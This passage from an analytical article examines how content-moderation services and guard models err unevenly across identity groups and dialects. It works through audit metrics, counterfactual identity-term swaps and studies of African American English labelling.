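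Google's flag rates also differed between groups. Its service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people that Hartmann and colleagues tested, although only half were harmful. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. In its discussion of ToxiGen sentences about Jewish and disabled people, the paper puts the service's false positive rate as high as 99%. Comparing flag rates would have exposed this problem, because the service flagged 96% of the sentences about Jewish people and about 52% of the ToxiGen sample as a whole. But Achara and Chhabra's four attributes didn't include religion.

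Google's topic categories may have caused some of these false positives, since the paper lists them among its category configurations. In *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier version of the audit, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) called the service's over-moderation "puzzling" and said they couldn't entirely rule out a mistake of their own. But the result held up when they tried different combinations of categories.

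On ToxiGen, Perspective had the lowest false positive rate of the five services, 1.2%, but it missed 75.4% of the harmful sentences. An auditor worried about censorship might still recommend it after looking only at false positives. In a sample of 7,800 sentences, half of them harmful, Perspective's rates work out to about 47 harmless sentences flagged and 2,940 harmful ones missed. Google's service flagged about 1,525 harmless sentences and missed about 1,385 harmful ones. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 61.6% for Perspective and 62.7% for Google.

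False positive rates near zero also cannot differ much between groups. If a service wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts about one group and 2% about another, the gap is only one percentage point, but it could still miss 60% of the attacks on one group and 90% of the attacks on the other.

Perspective would be easier for a developer to fix than Google's service. ROC AUC (AUC) is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Guessing gives 50%. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 82.9%, so its scores separated the two kinds of sentence fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the harmful ones. Google's AUC was 65.0%, so its scores separated them too poorly for a different threshold to fix the problem.

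### Pinned AUC

Hartmann and colleagues used pinned AUC to compare groups without choosing a threshold. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) traces this metric to a 2018 paper by Dixon and colleagues, which also introduced the false positive equality difference and the false negative equality difference. These two metrics measure how unevenly error rates are spread across groups.

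An auditor calculates pinned AUC by taking a sample of texts about a group, adding a random sample of the same size from the whole dataset, and computing the AUC of the mixture. The random sample is needed because an AUC computed only on texts about one group can miss a bias that affects all of them. If a classifier adds 0.3 to the score of every text about gay people, the harmful ones still score higher than the harmless ones, and the AUC for that group doesn't change. In the mixture, harmless texts about gay people may score higher than harmful texts about other subjects, which lowers the AUC.

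However, pinned AUC doesn't show the direction of the bias. The two invented classifiers below each give all texts of the same kind the same score, and both use a threshold of 0.5.

| | Harmful, about the group | Harmless, about the group | Harmful, other | Harmless, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-moderating classifier | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Under-moderating classifier | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

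The over-moderating classifier flags every harmless text about the group, and the under-moderating one misses every attack on it. Neither makes mistakes on other texts. Suppose the mixture has equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts about the group, and the same numbers about other subjects. A harmful text can then be paired with a harmless one in four equally common ways. Each classifier ranks three of the four correctly, so both have a pinned AUC of 75%.

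Borkan and colleagues measure over-moderation and under-moderation separately. Their background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC compares harmful texts about other subjects with harmless texts about the group. Their background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC compares harmless texts about other subjects with harmful texts about the group. The over-moderating classifier has a BPSN AUC of 0% and a BNSP AUC of 100%, and the under-moderating one has the reverse.

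Pinned AUC can also exaggerate or hide a bias when the groups have different shares of harmful text. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) recommends the separate measures for this reason. Balancing the groups, as Hartmann and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but pinned AUC still doesn't show the direction of the bias.

### Which groups fare worst

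The scores for text about women and text about LGBTQIA+ people show how much the answer depends on the dataset.

| Service | Civil Comments: women / LGBTQIA+ | ToxiGen: women / LGBTQIA+ | HateXplain: women / LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95% / 85% | 86% / 69% | 86% / 90% |
| Google | 61% / 60% | 76% / 57% | 68% / 83% |
| Microsoft | 73% / 60% | 71% / 49% | 76% / 75% |
| OpenAI | 79% / 72% | 82% / 86% | 86% / 95% |
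| Perspective | 94% / 86% | 90% / 73% | 89% / 89% |

Pinned AUC for text about LGBTQIA+ people was lower for all five services on Civil Comments and for four of them on ToxiGen. On HateXplain, it was higher for three services, by 15 percentage points for Google. An auditor who used only HateXplain might have concluded that these services treat LGBTQIA+ people particularly well.

Hartmann and colleagues' scores only partly support their claim that the services moderated text about women most accurately, followed by text about Black people. On Civil Comments, text about Black people had the lowest or second-lowest score for every service except Google's.

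Google's service had the most extreme differences. Its pinned AUC was 45% for text about disabled people on Civil Comments, 41% for the same group on ToxiGen, and 31% for text about Jewish people on HateXplain. All three are below 50%, which means that a harmless text in these mixtures scored higher than a harmful one more often than not.

Hartmann and colleagues give error rates for individual groups only in their discussion, without a full table, so a reader can't check equalized odds group by group. They report that the services tended to over-moderate text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. They also report that most services often missed attacks on disabled people, and that attacks on Asian and Latinx people were more likely to get through, especially with Microsoft's service. Yet Amazon's and Perspective's pinned AUCs for text about disabled people were 80% or higher. This is possible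 because a service can score attacks on disabled people higher than harmless text and still score most of them below the threshold.

Some of these comparisons use small samples. The ToxiGen sample has 202 sentences about women, and the Civil Comments sample has 130 comments about Latinx people. With 65 harmless comments, a measured false positive rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

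### A misprint, disputed labels and familiar data

OpenAI's ToxiGen result can't be right as printed. When half the texts are harmful, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. OpenAI's printed error rates of 5.6% and 33.2% would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. For the other four services, the reported ToxiGen accuracy matches this calculation to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

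The 2024 version gives OpenAI a false positive rate of 33.2% and a false negative rate of 56.0%, which would mean an accuracy of only 55.4%. With the same false negative rate, a false positive rate of 3.32% would give exactly the accuracy reported. The 2024 false positive rate probably has a misplaced decimal point, and the 2025 version probably misprints 56.0% as 5.6% in the wrong column. If so, OpenAI's service missed more than half of ToxiGen's harmful sentences, much as it did on SBIC, and Google's had the lowest miss rate of the five.

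The HateXplain sample probably wasn't balanced as described, because all five services' accuracies fit their error rates only if about 59% of the posts were hateful. This doesn't affect the error rates, which are calculated separately for harmful and harmless posts.

The labels are open to dispute too. For a later experiment, two of the auditors reread 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives from ToxiGen and HateXplain. They judged that 7% to 12% of each service's false negatives weren't hateful. They also judged that 13% of Perspective's false positives and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful, but only 2% or 3% of the other services'. They were unsure about another 9% to 18%. On a sample that both coded, their agreement was only moderate to substantial, even after they excluded texts that either found unclear.

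Corrections of this size would barely improve Perspective's result on ToxiGen. If 11% of its misses were really harmless, its false negative rate would fall from 75% to about 73%. But the auditors reread only the texts on which a service and the dataset disagreed, so they would have missed a harmless joke that the annotators labelled hateful and the service flagged.

A service may also do well on a dataset because its developer trained it on the same texts. Hartmann and colleagues suspected this of Amazon's service, which had an accuracy of 92.2% and an AUC of 97.4% on Civil Comments, compared with AUCs of 73% to 79% on the other datasets. Perspective's AUC was 97.2% on Civil Comments and 70% to 83% elsewhere. Jigsaw makes Perspective and also published Civil Comments, so Perspective's definition of toxicity would closely match the dataset's labels even if it had not been trained on the test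 comments.

Civil Comments might be easier to classify. Its comments are longer, and the auditors used only those on which all the labellers agreed. Microsoft's AUC was also about 14 points higher there than on the other datasets, though OpenAI's was 87% on Civil Comments, ToxiGen and HateXplain alike. The suspicion about Amazon is reasonable but unproven, and its results on the other three datasets are a safer guide to how it would handle unfamiliar text.

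### Newer models

OpenAI has since retired the model that Hartmann and colleagues tested. Recent studies of guard models and general language models cover more systems, but many combine the two kinds of error into one score or measure something other than a safe/unsafe decision.

Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *GuardEval*, combined 13 existing datasets into a benchmark and used it to train their own guard model, GGuard. On the benchmark's prompts, they report these macro F1 scores:

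| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GGuard | 0.832 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.713 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.641 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.614 |
| WildGuard | 0.278 |

An F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for safe texts. On balanced data, a classifier that flags 10% of harmless texts and misses 40% of harmful ones has a macro F1 of about 0.74, and so does one that flags 40% and misses 10%. The scores therefore don't show whether a model over-moderates or under-moderates. The paper also doesn't break errors down by group or say which version of OpenAI's model it tested.

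GGuard was trained on data from the same sources as the test, which gave it an advantage. WildGuard had a similar advantage on its own developers' test set, where it scored 0.889. GGuard's lead was much smaller on HateCheck, a separate set of short test sentences for hate speech classifiers, where it scored 0.87, Llama Guard 0.82 and OpenAI 0.80. Some of GuardEval's labels are also strange. A request for Jeff Bezos's home address is labeled safe, so the three guard models that flagged it were marked wrong. A request for a dictionary of terms related to domestic violence in Paris is labeled unsafe.

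*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports separate error rates for Llama Guard 3. Without worked examples in its prompt, the model flagged 18.4% of unbiased texts and missed 44.0% of biased ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of the same size, flagged 68.6% and missed 10.8%. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared guard models with general models and similarly found that those with fewer false alarms tended to miss more harmful content.

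Majumdar and colleagues also compared nine characteristics that a text might target, such as race, disability and age. Llama Guard's false negative rate differed by as much as 51 percentage points between characteristics, and its false positive rate by less than 5. This suggests very uneven protection, but the model also had to name the characteristic under attack correctly. An attack on Mexicans counted as missed if the model labelled it racial and the dataset labelled it an attack on nationality. The test also included sentences that merely linked a gender with an occupation, which a guard model isn't normally meant to block. On one dataset of such sentences, Llama Guard caught none of the texts labelled biased, even with ten examples in its prompt.

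*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared how seven systems, including Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, rated hate speech about 125 groups. According to PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals*, the systems agreed most about attacks based on sexual orientation, race and gender, and least about those based on education, special interests or social class. Agreement doesn't show that the systems are accurate, since all seven could miss the same attack. But where they disagree, a group's protection depends on which system a company uses.

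Comparing groups fairly also requires similar texts about each of them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how often chat models refuse requests, warns that raw refusal rates can mislead because some groups appear more often in the toxic part of a benchmark and others in the harmless part. Even in a balanced dataset, the harmless texts about one group can be harder to classify than those about another.

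Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, prompted four general language models to classify HateCheck's sentences. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 wrongly flagged sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On sentences that were identical except for the group named, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

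The gaps in missed hate speech were harder to explain away. On sentences identical except for the group targeted, Hy4 Preview missed attacks on women 8.3 percentage points more often than attacks on the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Even so, both models had a balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences, of about 96%. Adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't reliably close either gap. The definition left out immigration status, and Hy4 Preview then missed 13 attacks on immigrants that it had caught without the definition. If guard models respond to written policies in the same way, a developer could weaken a group's protection by leaving that group off the list.

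## Identity words: what happens when only the group named changes

Two groups' error rates can differ because the texts about one group are harder to classify. An auditor can rule out this explanation by changing only the group a sentence names, as Wang and Song did with some of HateCheck's sentences. If "My neighbour is Muslim" gets a higher harm score than "My neighbour is Christian", the change of word must have caused the difference. Researchers call this a counterfactual test because it shows how the classifier would have scored the text if it had named someone else. It measures bias about the people a text mentions, not about its author or dialect.

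### The score and its sign

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, called the requirement counterfactual token fairness. Let f(x) be the score a classifier gives to text x, and let x′ be the same text with one identity term swapped for another. The classifier satisfies the requirement if, for every text and every swap on the auditor's list:

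| f(x) − f(x′) | ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. Hartmann and colleagues used a signed version in the second of their three experiments:

counterfactual token fairness score = f(text naming the dominant group) − f(text naming the marginalised group)

A negative score means naming the marginalised group makes the text look more harmful. One example is the sentence "Being X is fun", with scores averaged across all five services.

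| Marginalised group | Dominant group | Counterfactual token fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish: 0.40 | Christian: 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Muslim: 0.42 | Christian: 0.36 | −0.06 |
| LGBTQIA+: 0.31 | Straight: 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Female: 0.16 | Male: 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Asian: 0.21 | White: 0.33 | 0.12 |

A service that gave these scores would pass every sentence at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.4 it would flag the sentences about being Jewish and Muslim and pass the one about being Christian. In an example from TensorFlow, "I am a lesbian" scores 0.51 and "I am a man" scores 0.2, so even the usual threshold of 0.5 would flag only the first. But those sentences differ in both gender and sexual orientation, so the scores don't show which of the two the classifier responded to.

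The fairness score also depends on the comparison group. "Being Asian is fun" gets a higher harm score than "Being female is fun", but its fairness score looks much better because "white" scores 0.33 and "male" only 0.18. A positive fairness score can therefore mean that the services react to the word "white".

Averaging signed score changes can also hide bias. If a swap raises the harm score by 0.3 in one sentence and lowers it by 0.3 in another, the mean change is 0. Garg and colleagues average the absolute differences, which would give 0.3 here.

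### When the swap changes the right answer

The test assumes that both versions of a sentence deserve the same label. Garg and colleagues give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" as a pair that violates this assumption. People often use the first as an insult and hardly ever use the second that way, so a good classifier should score them differently. Forcing the scores to match would leave gay people with less protection.

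A comment that attacks a group through a stereotype usually stops making sense as an attack when it names another group. Garg and colleagues expected this problem to be rarer in harmless comments, so they concentrated on those. They note, however, that changing the group in "black power" can produce "white power", which means something quite different.

Hartmann and colleagues also separated hateful sentences from harmless ones and chose mostly short, explicit statements. Even so, one of their example pairs comes from a post claiming that Jews run the government. This is an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, and the same claim about Christians isn't an equivalent slander. A service would be right to score the version about Jews higher, but the test would count the difference as bias.

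### How "gay" came to look toxic

The idea goes back to Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), the Jigsaw team that introduced pinned AUC. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, they trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

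The cause was the mix of comments in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set from the same source, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 6% of those containing "heterosexual". A classifier that treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity would therefore have been right more often than not. The training data contained too few harmless uses of the word for the classifier to learn otherwise.

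To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, by putting identity terms into templates. A harmless template was "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", and a toxic one was "I hate all [identity]". They compared error rates for 51 terms. Because every term appeared in the same templates, differences in what people write about each group couldn't affect the comparison.

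As a remedy, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the worst-affected terms harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments by length because short comments were more often toxic and the classifier was sensitive to length. The total deviation of the terms' false positive rates from the overall rate fell by 29%, though much of the variation between terms remained. Adding the same number of random passages slightly increased the deviation. The AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959.

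Garg and colleagues found a starker case in a classifier trained on similar Wikipedia comments. It scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. They then replaced every identity term on a list with the same placeholder, which guarantees equal scores for sentences that differ only in those terms. Both sentences scored 0.61, so with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would flag both, although they are harmless.

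Penalising the classifier during training for giving different scores to sentences that differed only in an identity term worked better. With a strong penalty, both example sentences scored 0.14. But among toxic comments with identity terms, the new classifier missed 83 that the original had caught and caught only 20 that the original had missed. In 27 of those 83 comments, changing the group would have changed the correct label. For identity terms left out of training, the average gap between scores fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

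### Thirty-four terms and five services

Hartmann and colleagues chose 34 terms for eight marginalised groups and matched each term with a dominant counterpart, such as "straight" for "gay" and "Christian" for "Muslim". They made 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates, which average five words. They made another 9,190 pairs by swapping terms in HateXplain posts, which average 20 words and provide a more natural context.

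Neither set covers the groups evenly. The templates supply 1,514 sentences for each term they include, so 25,738 pairs cover only 17 of the 34 terms. Nine of the 17 refer to LGBTQIA+ people and none refer to disabled people. Dixon and colleagues' terms included "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed", but Hartmann and colleagues' list used words such as "disabled" and "handicapped" instead.

In the natural pairs, 85% of the posts are hateful, which leaves few harmless ones for some groups. There are roughly 665 harmless posts about women, but only 45 about Asian people, 17 about disabled people and 11 about Latinx people. A similar imbalance caused errors in Dixon and colleagues' classifier. If a model were trained on HateXplain, most of these ordinary group names would appear mainly in hateful posts in its training data.

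LGBTQIA+ terms had the strongest negative scores, and the effect appeared for every service in both sets. The mean for "gay" was −0.24, compared with −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. If a harmless sentence scored 0.30 with "straight" and a service added 0.24 when the word was changed to "gay", the new score would be 0.54, which would cross a threshold of 0.5. An audit that used only the broader label would have missed most of this effect.

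Differences were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. Scores can't go above 1, so a group's name can add little to a sentence that already scores 0.95. Amazon's service showed the strongest negative bias overall, against terms for Muslims and Jews, but the effect disappeared in hateful sentences.

The services mostly gave terms for Latinx people lower harm scores than the equivalent terms for white people, and showed little sign of bias against terms for Asian people. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the services' training data contained too few attacks on these groups, which would fit their finding that attacks on them more often go undetected. But they compared "Latino" with "white man" and "Asian" with "white", so the white terms may instead have scored higher because the services learned to associate "white" with arguments about race. Comparing all these terms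 with a word such as "tall" would help show which explanation is right.

Google's result is harder to explain. Its service had done so badly on text about Muslims in the first experiment that Hartmann and colleagues expected a large negative score for Muslim terms, but they didn't find one. They suggest that the service was reacting to related words such as "Islam". This could explain the result on the templates, which used only "Muslim", but it fits the natural posts less well, because "Islam" was one of the terms they swapped there. Google's category for religion and belief may also explain the result. If "Muslim" and "Christian" both raise the score, swapping one for the other changes little, even though the service over-moderates text about both religions.

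### Finding the words behind a mistake

In their third experiment, Hartmann and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one added. Here they divide the harm score among the words. The auditor hides some words, sends the altered text to the service, and records how the score changes when a word is restored. A word's effect can depend on which other words are visible, so its Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the words could be restored.

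Take the two-word text "gay wedding", with invented scores:

| Words visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| "gay" | 0.50 |
| "wedding" | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.40 |

Restoring "gay" first raises the score by 0.40, and restoring it after "wedding" raises the score by 0.35. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. The same calculation gives "wedding" a value of −0.075. The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the score with both words shown and the score with both hidden.

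A 20-word sentence has more than a million combinations of hidden and visible words, so software estimates the values from a sample. Even with sampling, the experiment needed more than a million queries. To limit the cost, Hartmann and colleagues analysed only the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain. The results therefore show which words contributed to errors, but not how often the same words helped a service reach the right decision.

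Group names contributed heavily to false positives. For OpenAI's service on ToxiGen, the five largest contributors were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 were identity terms. Words that contributed to missed hate speech were often pleasant or neutral, such as "lucky", "health" and "brave".

The two auditors who reread a sample of the mistakes also coded the likely reason for each. The table shows what share of each service's false positives received each of three codes.

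| Service | Neutral mention of a group | Description of a hateful topic | Counter-speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20% | 16% | 9% |
| Google | 18% | 35% | 9% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 9% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 15% | 12% | 6% |
| Perspective | 6% | 16% | 9% |

A description of a hateful topic might report a political event without endorsing hatred. Counter-speech opposes a hateful statement, often by quoting it, so it can contain nearly all the words of the original attack, and the classifier has to detect that the writer rejects them. The remaining codes included misread dialect and reclaimed slurs, which are difficult more because of how a text is written than because of whom it mentions.

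These percentages are shares of each service's mistakes, so they don't show how often a service makes each kind. Google's 18% represents far more sentences than OpenAI's 15% because Google's service wrongly flagged far more sentences overall. The coding also isn't independent evidence about group names, because the auditors looked at the Shapley values while coding and used the "neutral mention" code when the group's name was the only word that stood out as raising the score.

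Among the missed hateful texts, 19% to 28% were implicit hate speech, and another 8% to 15% referred to the target by an unfamiliar name or paraphrase. A classifier that relies on familiar group names is likely to flag harmless sentences that contain those names and miss attacks that avoid them.

### Why OpenAI's service looks both best and worst

Hartmann and colleagues concluded from the swaps that OpenAI's service "seems the least biased, across groups and datasets". But Achara and Chhabra found that it had the largest gaps in flag rates of the four services they tested, especially for sexual orientation. Both findings can be true, because Hartmann and colleagues changed a word in a fixed sentence, while Achara and Chhabra compared different comments about different groups.

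A classifier with equal error rates for two groups still has a gap in flag rates when people abuse one group more than the other. If the classifier ignores the groups' names, its counterfactual token fairness score is 0 despite that gap, because swapping the names doesn't change its output.

Real differences in hostility probably don't explain all of OpenAI's gap, since the crowd workers' toxicity ratings for comments about gay and straight people differed by much less. The rest could come from words that often accompany a group's name in news comments, such as "marriage" or "sex". Swapping the group's name can't reveal a reaction to those words because it leaves them in place, and five-word templates contain hardly any of them.

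The two audits also measured different outputs. Achara and Chhabra counted decisions at a threshold of 0.5, while Hartmann and colleagues averaged differences in scores. A score difference, however small or large, affects the count only when it puts two versions of a text on opposite sides of the threshold. Services also use the scale differently. If a service scores most harmless sentences below 0.05, the differences between them will be tiny even when one group's name triples the score.

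The model may have differed too. Hartmann and colleagues list the version as text-moderation-001, and Achara and Chhabra tested text-moderation-007.

OpenAI's service ranked as the least biased, but it still scored LGBTQIA+ terms higher than their counterparts, and "gay" was one of the main contributors to its false positives on ToxiGen. A more direct test would be to swap the group names in the Jigsaw comments that Achara and Chhabra used and count how many decisions change. That would show how much of the flag-rate gap comes from the names.

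### OpenAI's black blankets

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that OpenAI found in its own tests that earlier versions of its classifier confidently labelled the text "black women." as hateful. The classifier could also label "all immigrants." as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful.

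Their remedy used templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They labelled the sentence hateful when the subject was a demographic group, such as "Latino", and safe when it was a random object, such as "black blanket". They wanted to teach the classifier that neither an insult nor a group's name is hateful by itself, but that the combination is.

The paper's examples cover only part of this lesson. "Black blanket is selfish" shows that the word "black" and an insult can appear together in a safe sentence. But "Latino" appears only in a hateful sentence, so a classifier could fit both examples by flagging any text that names a group of people. Dixon and colleagues addressed this more directly by adding harmless passages that contained the group names.

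Markov and colleagues report that adding 69,000 curated examples raised average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. To calculate average precision, an auditor ranks the texts from highest score to lowest. For each harmful text, the auditor calculates the share of texts ranked at or above it that are harmful, then averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1.

Average precision can improve without any change in how the classifier treats a particular group. Suppose the classifier ranks four texts in this order, from highest score to lowest: "I am a gay man", an attack, a recipe, and another attack. Attacks make up 1/2 of the texts ranked down to the first attack and 2/4 of those down to the second, so average precision is 0.50. If the second attack moves above the recipe, the shares become 1/2 and 2/3 and average precision rises to 0.58, but "I am a gay man" still has the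 highest score.

The published figure covers all hateful content together. To measure the remaining gap, OpenAI would need to report error rates by group, or the results of swaps, before and after adding the template examples. The gain also depended on the training method. With a second method, meant to help the model apply what it learned from public data to OpenAI's own traffic, the same examples slightly lowered average precision, from 0.491 to 0.476. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from that traffic raised average precision far more than the templates did, to 0.843 with the original method.

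Markov and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully eliminate the bias and that the word "gay" might still raise the hate score. OpenAI's developer document of June 2026 describes the same remedy and repeats the improvement from 0.417 to 0.551, which applies to an earlier version. For the current model, the document gives average precision for each category of harm, including 0.790 for hate, but does not break the results down by group.

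### Slurs and harmless mentions on Twitch

The live-streaming platform Twitch gives streamers a moderation classifier called AutoMod, which holds chat messages for review. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) used private channels to send AutoMod more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. With its discrimination filters at their strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful comments.

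The counterfactual test used 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur. Replacing each group's ordinary name with a slur for the same group led AutoMod to catch all 110. Both versions of each message are hateful, so AutoMod should have flagged both. The test shows that AutoMod reacted to the slurs after missing the hostility in the rest of the message. It doesn't show that AutoMod treats one group worse than another, because the targeted group stayed the same.

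Shukla and colleagues also tested whether AutoMod follows Twitch's policy of allowing some sensitive words when people use them in an empowering way. They chose 20 sensitive words and phrases and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write harmless sentences containing them, such as statements of support or educational remarks. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. It held back a message that all LGBTQ people should live freely, but let through one calling for a separate class for trans students so they wouldn't "gross me out".

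These rates don't apply to group names in general. Shukla and colleagues chose the phrases because they were sensitive, and the phrases also included a swear word and the name of the terrorist group ISIS. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only about 2% of harmless ToxiGen sentences, which also concern minority groups. AutoMod therefore seems to react to particular words, and a streamer whose viewers often use those words in friendly conversation would see many more false positives than the ToxiGen result suggests.

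## Dialect and language: ordinary speech scored as harmful

Twitch's AutoMod seems to rely heavily on vocabulary. A classifier that does this may also misjudge ordinary speech that differs from most of its training text. Researchers have looked for this problem mainly in African American English (AAE).

African American English (AAE) has its own grammar. Speakers can leave out "is" and "are", as in "She at the library studying", and can express one negation with two negative words, as in "I ain't bothering nobody". They can also use "be" for habitual actions, so "He be working Saturdays" means that he regularly works on Saturdays. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) pairs the first two sentences with Standard American English versions that mean the same. None of the three sentences is rude, so a moderation classifier should not score them as more harmful than their Standard American English equivalents.

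Many Black Americans use AAE only in some situations or not at all, and some people who use it aren't Black. A classifier can therefore treat AAE differently from Black authors' writing as a whole. The identity-term tests measured how classifiers treat text that mentions Black people, which can differ from how they treat either.

### How researchers infer dialect from a tweet

Twitter accounts don't usually state the author's race or dialect, so most studies of African American English (AAE) rely on a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016. They matched millions of tweets to census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from, and found which words were associated with Black, white, Hispanic and Asian populations. The model uses those words to estimate how much of a tweet's language is associated with each group. Researchers typically count a tweet as AAE if the Black share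 is at least 80%, and compare it with "white-aligned" tweets chosen in the same way.

Tweets with a high Black share tend to contain spellings and sentence structures that linguists associate with AAE. But the model also gives high Black or white shares to some texts that contain no grammar that would distinguish one dialect from another. In Ghimire's samples, it gives "Smh", internet shorthand for "shaking my head", a Black share of 0.90, and "Roll Tide Roll!!!", a cheer for the University of Alabama's football team, a white share of 0.975.

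The model's estimates are a poor guide to the race of a tweet's author. Their correlation with the race that Twitter users reported in a survey was only 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes inferring dialect from text as contested and warns that it can become a proxy for race.

The method also creates a problem for studies of moderation. If people in mostly Black neighbourhoods tweet a particular swear word more often, the model learns to treat that word as a sign of AAE. A sample of "AAE tweets" will then contain extra swearing partly because of how researchers selected the tweets.

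### Offensive to whom?

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two datasets that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers. In the first, published in 2017, crowd workers had labeled about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. In the second, published in 2018, crowd workers had labeled about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

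The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely the workers were to label it offensive (correlation 0.42) or abusive (0.35). The correlations with the two hate labels were much weaker (−0.06 and 0.14), so the workers seem to have associated AAE with coarse language far more than with attacks on groups.

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets it hadn't seen. Among tweets that the workers hadn't labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset gave that label to 46.3% of AAE tweets and 9.0% of white-aligned tweets. The other classifier's false positive rates for the "abusive" label were 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for white-aligned tweets. These rates could understate the problem, because they leave out any harmless AAE tweets that the workers had labelled offensive or abusive.

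The researchers also ran both classifiers on two larger collections of tweets, one labeled only with inferred dialect and the other with each author's self-reported race. The table shows the average probability that each classifier gave to the harmful label.

| Tweets compared | "Offensive" (2017 dataset) | "Abusive" (2018 dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| AAE / white-aligned | 38.7% / 18.5% | 24.6% / 11.4% |
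| By Black authors / by white authors | 20.0% / 13.5% | 10.8% / 7.4% |

The probabilities are about twice as high for AAE as for white-aligned English, but only about 1.5 times as high for Black authors as for white authors. A smaller gap between authors makes sense, since Black authors write many tweets that don't resemble AAE. Nobody labelled these tweets as harmful or harmless, so the comparison assumes that tweets in the two groups are equally toxic on average.

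Sap and colleagues then tested whether the labels would change if people knew more about a tweet. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the text, some also saw the inferred dialect, and others were asked to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

| What workers were told | Could offend someone | Offensive to the worker |
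|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Inferred dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The drop from 26.9% to 23.2% could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the other differences from the first row. So the same words got different labels depending on what the worker knew about the dialect or the author. A classifier trained on labels from people who saw only the text learns the harsher judgements.

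Labeling fewer texts "offensive" does not necessarily make the labels more accurate. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Asking AAE speakers would be a better check of accuracy.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared how three Black annotators fluent in AAE and nine people who didn't speak it labelled the emotions in 406 tweets with many AAE features. The non-speakers saw more disgust in these tweets but less of every other emotion. Features such as the n-word, or "his ass" used to mean "him", influenced the non-speakers' labels more than the speakers'. An emotion label isn't a judgement of harm, and about a quarter of the AAE tweets had only one annotator. Still, the result suggests that non-speakers take some swearing more seriously than AAE speakers do.

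### Is it just the swearing?

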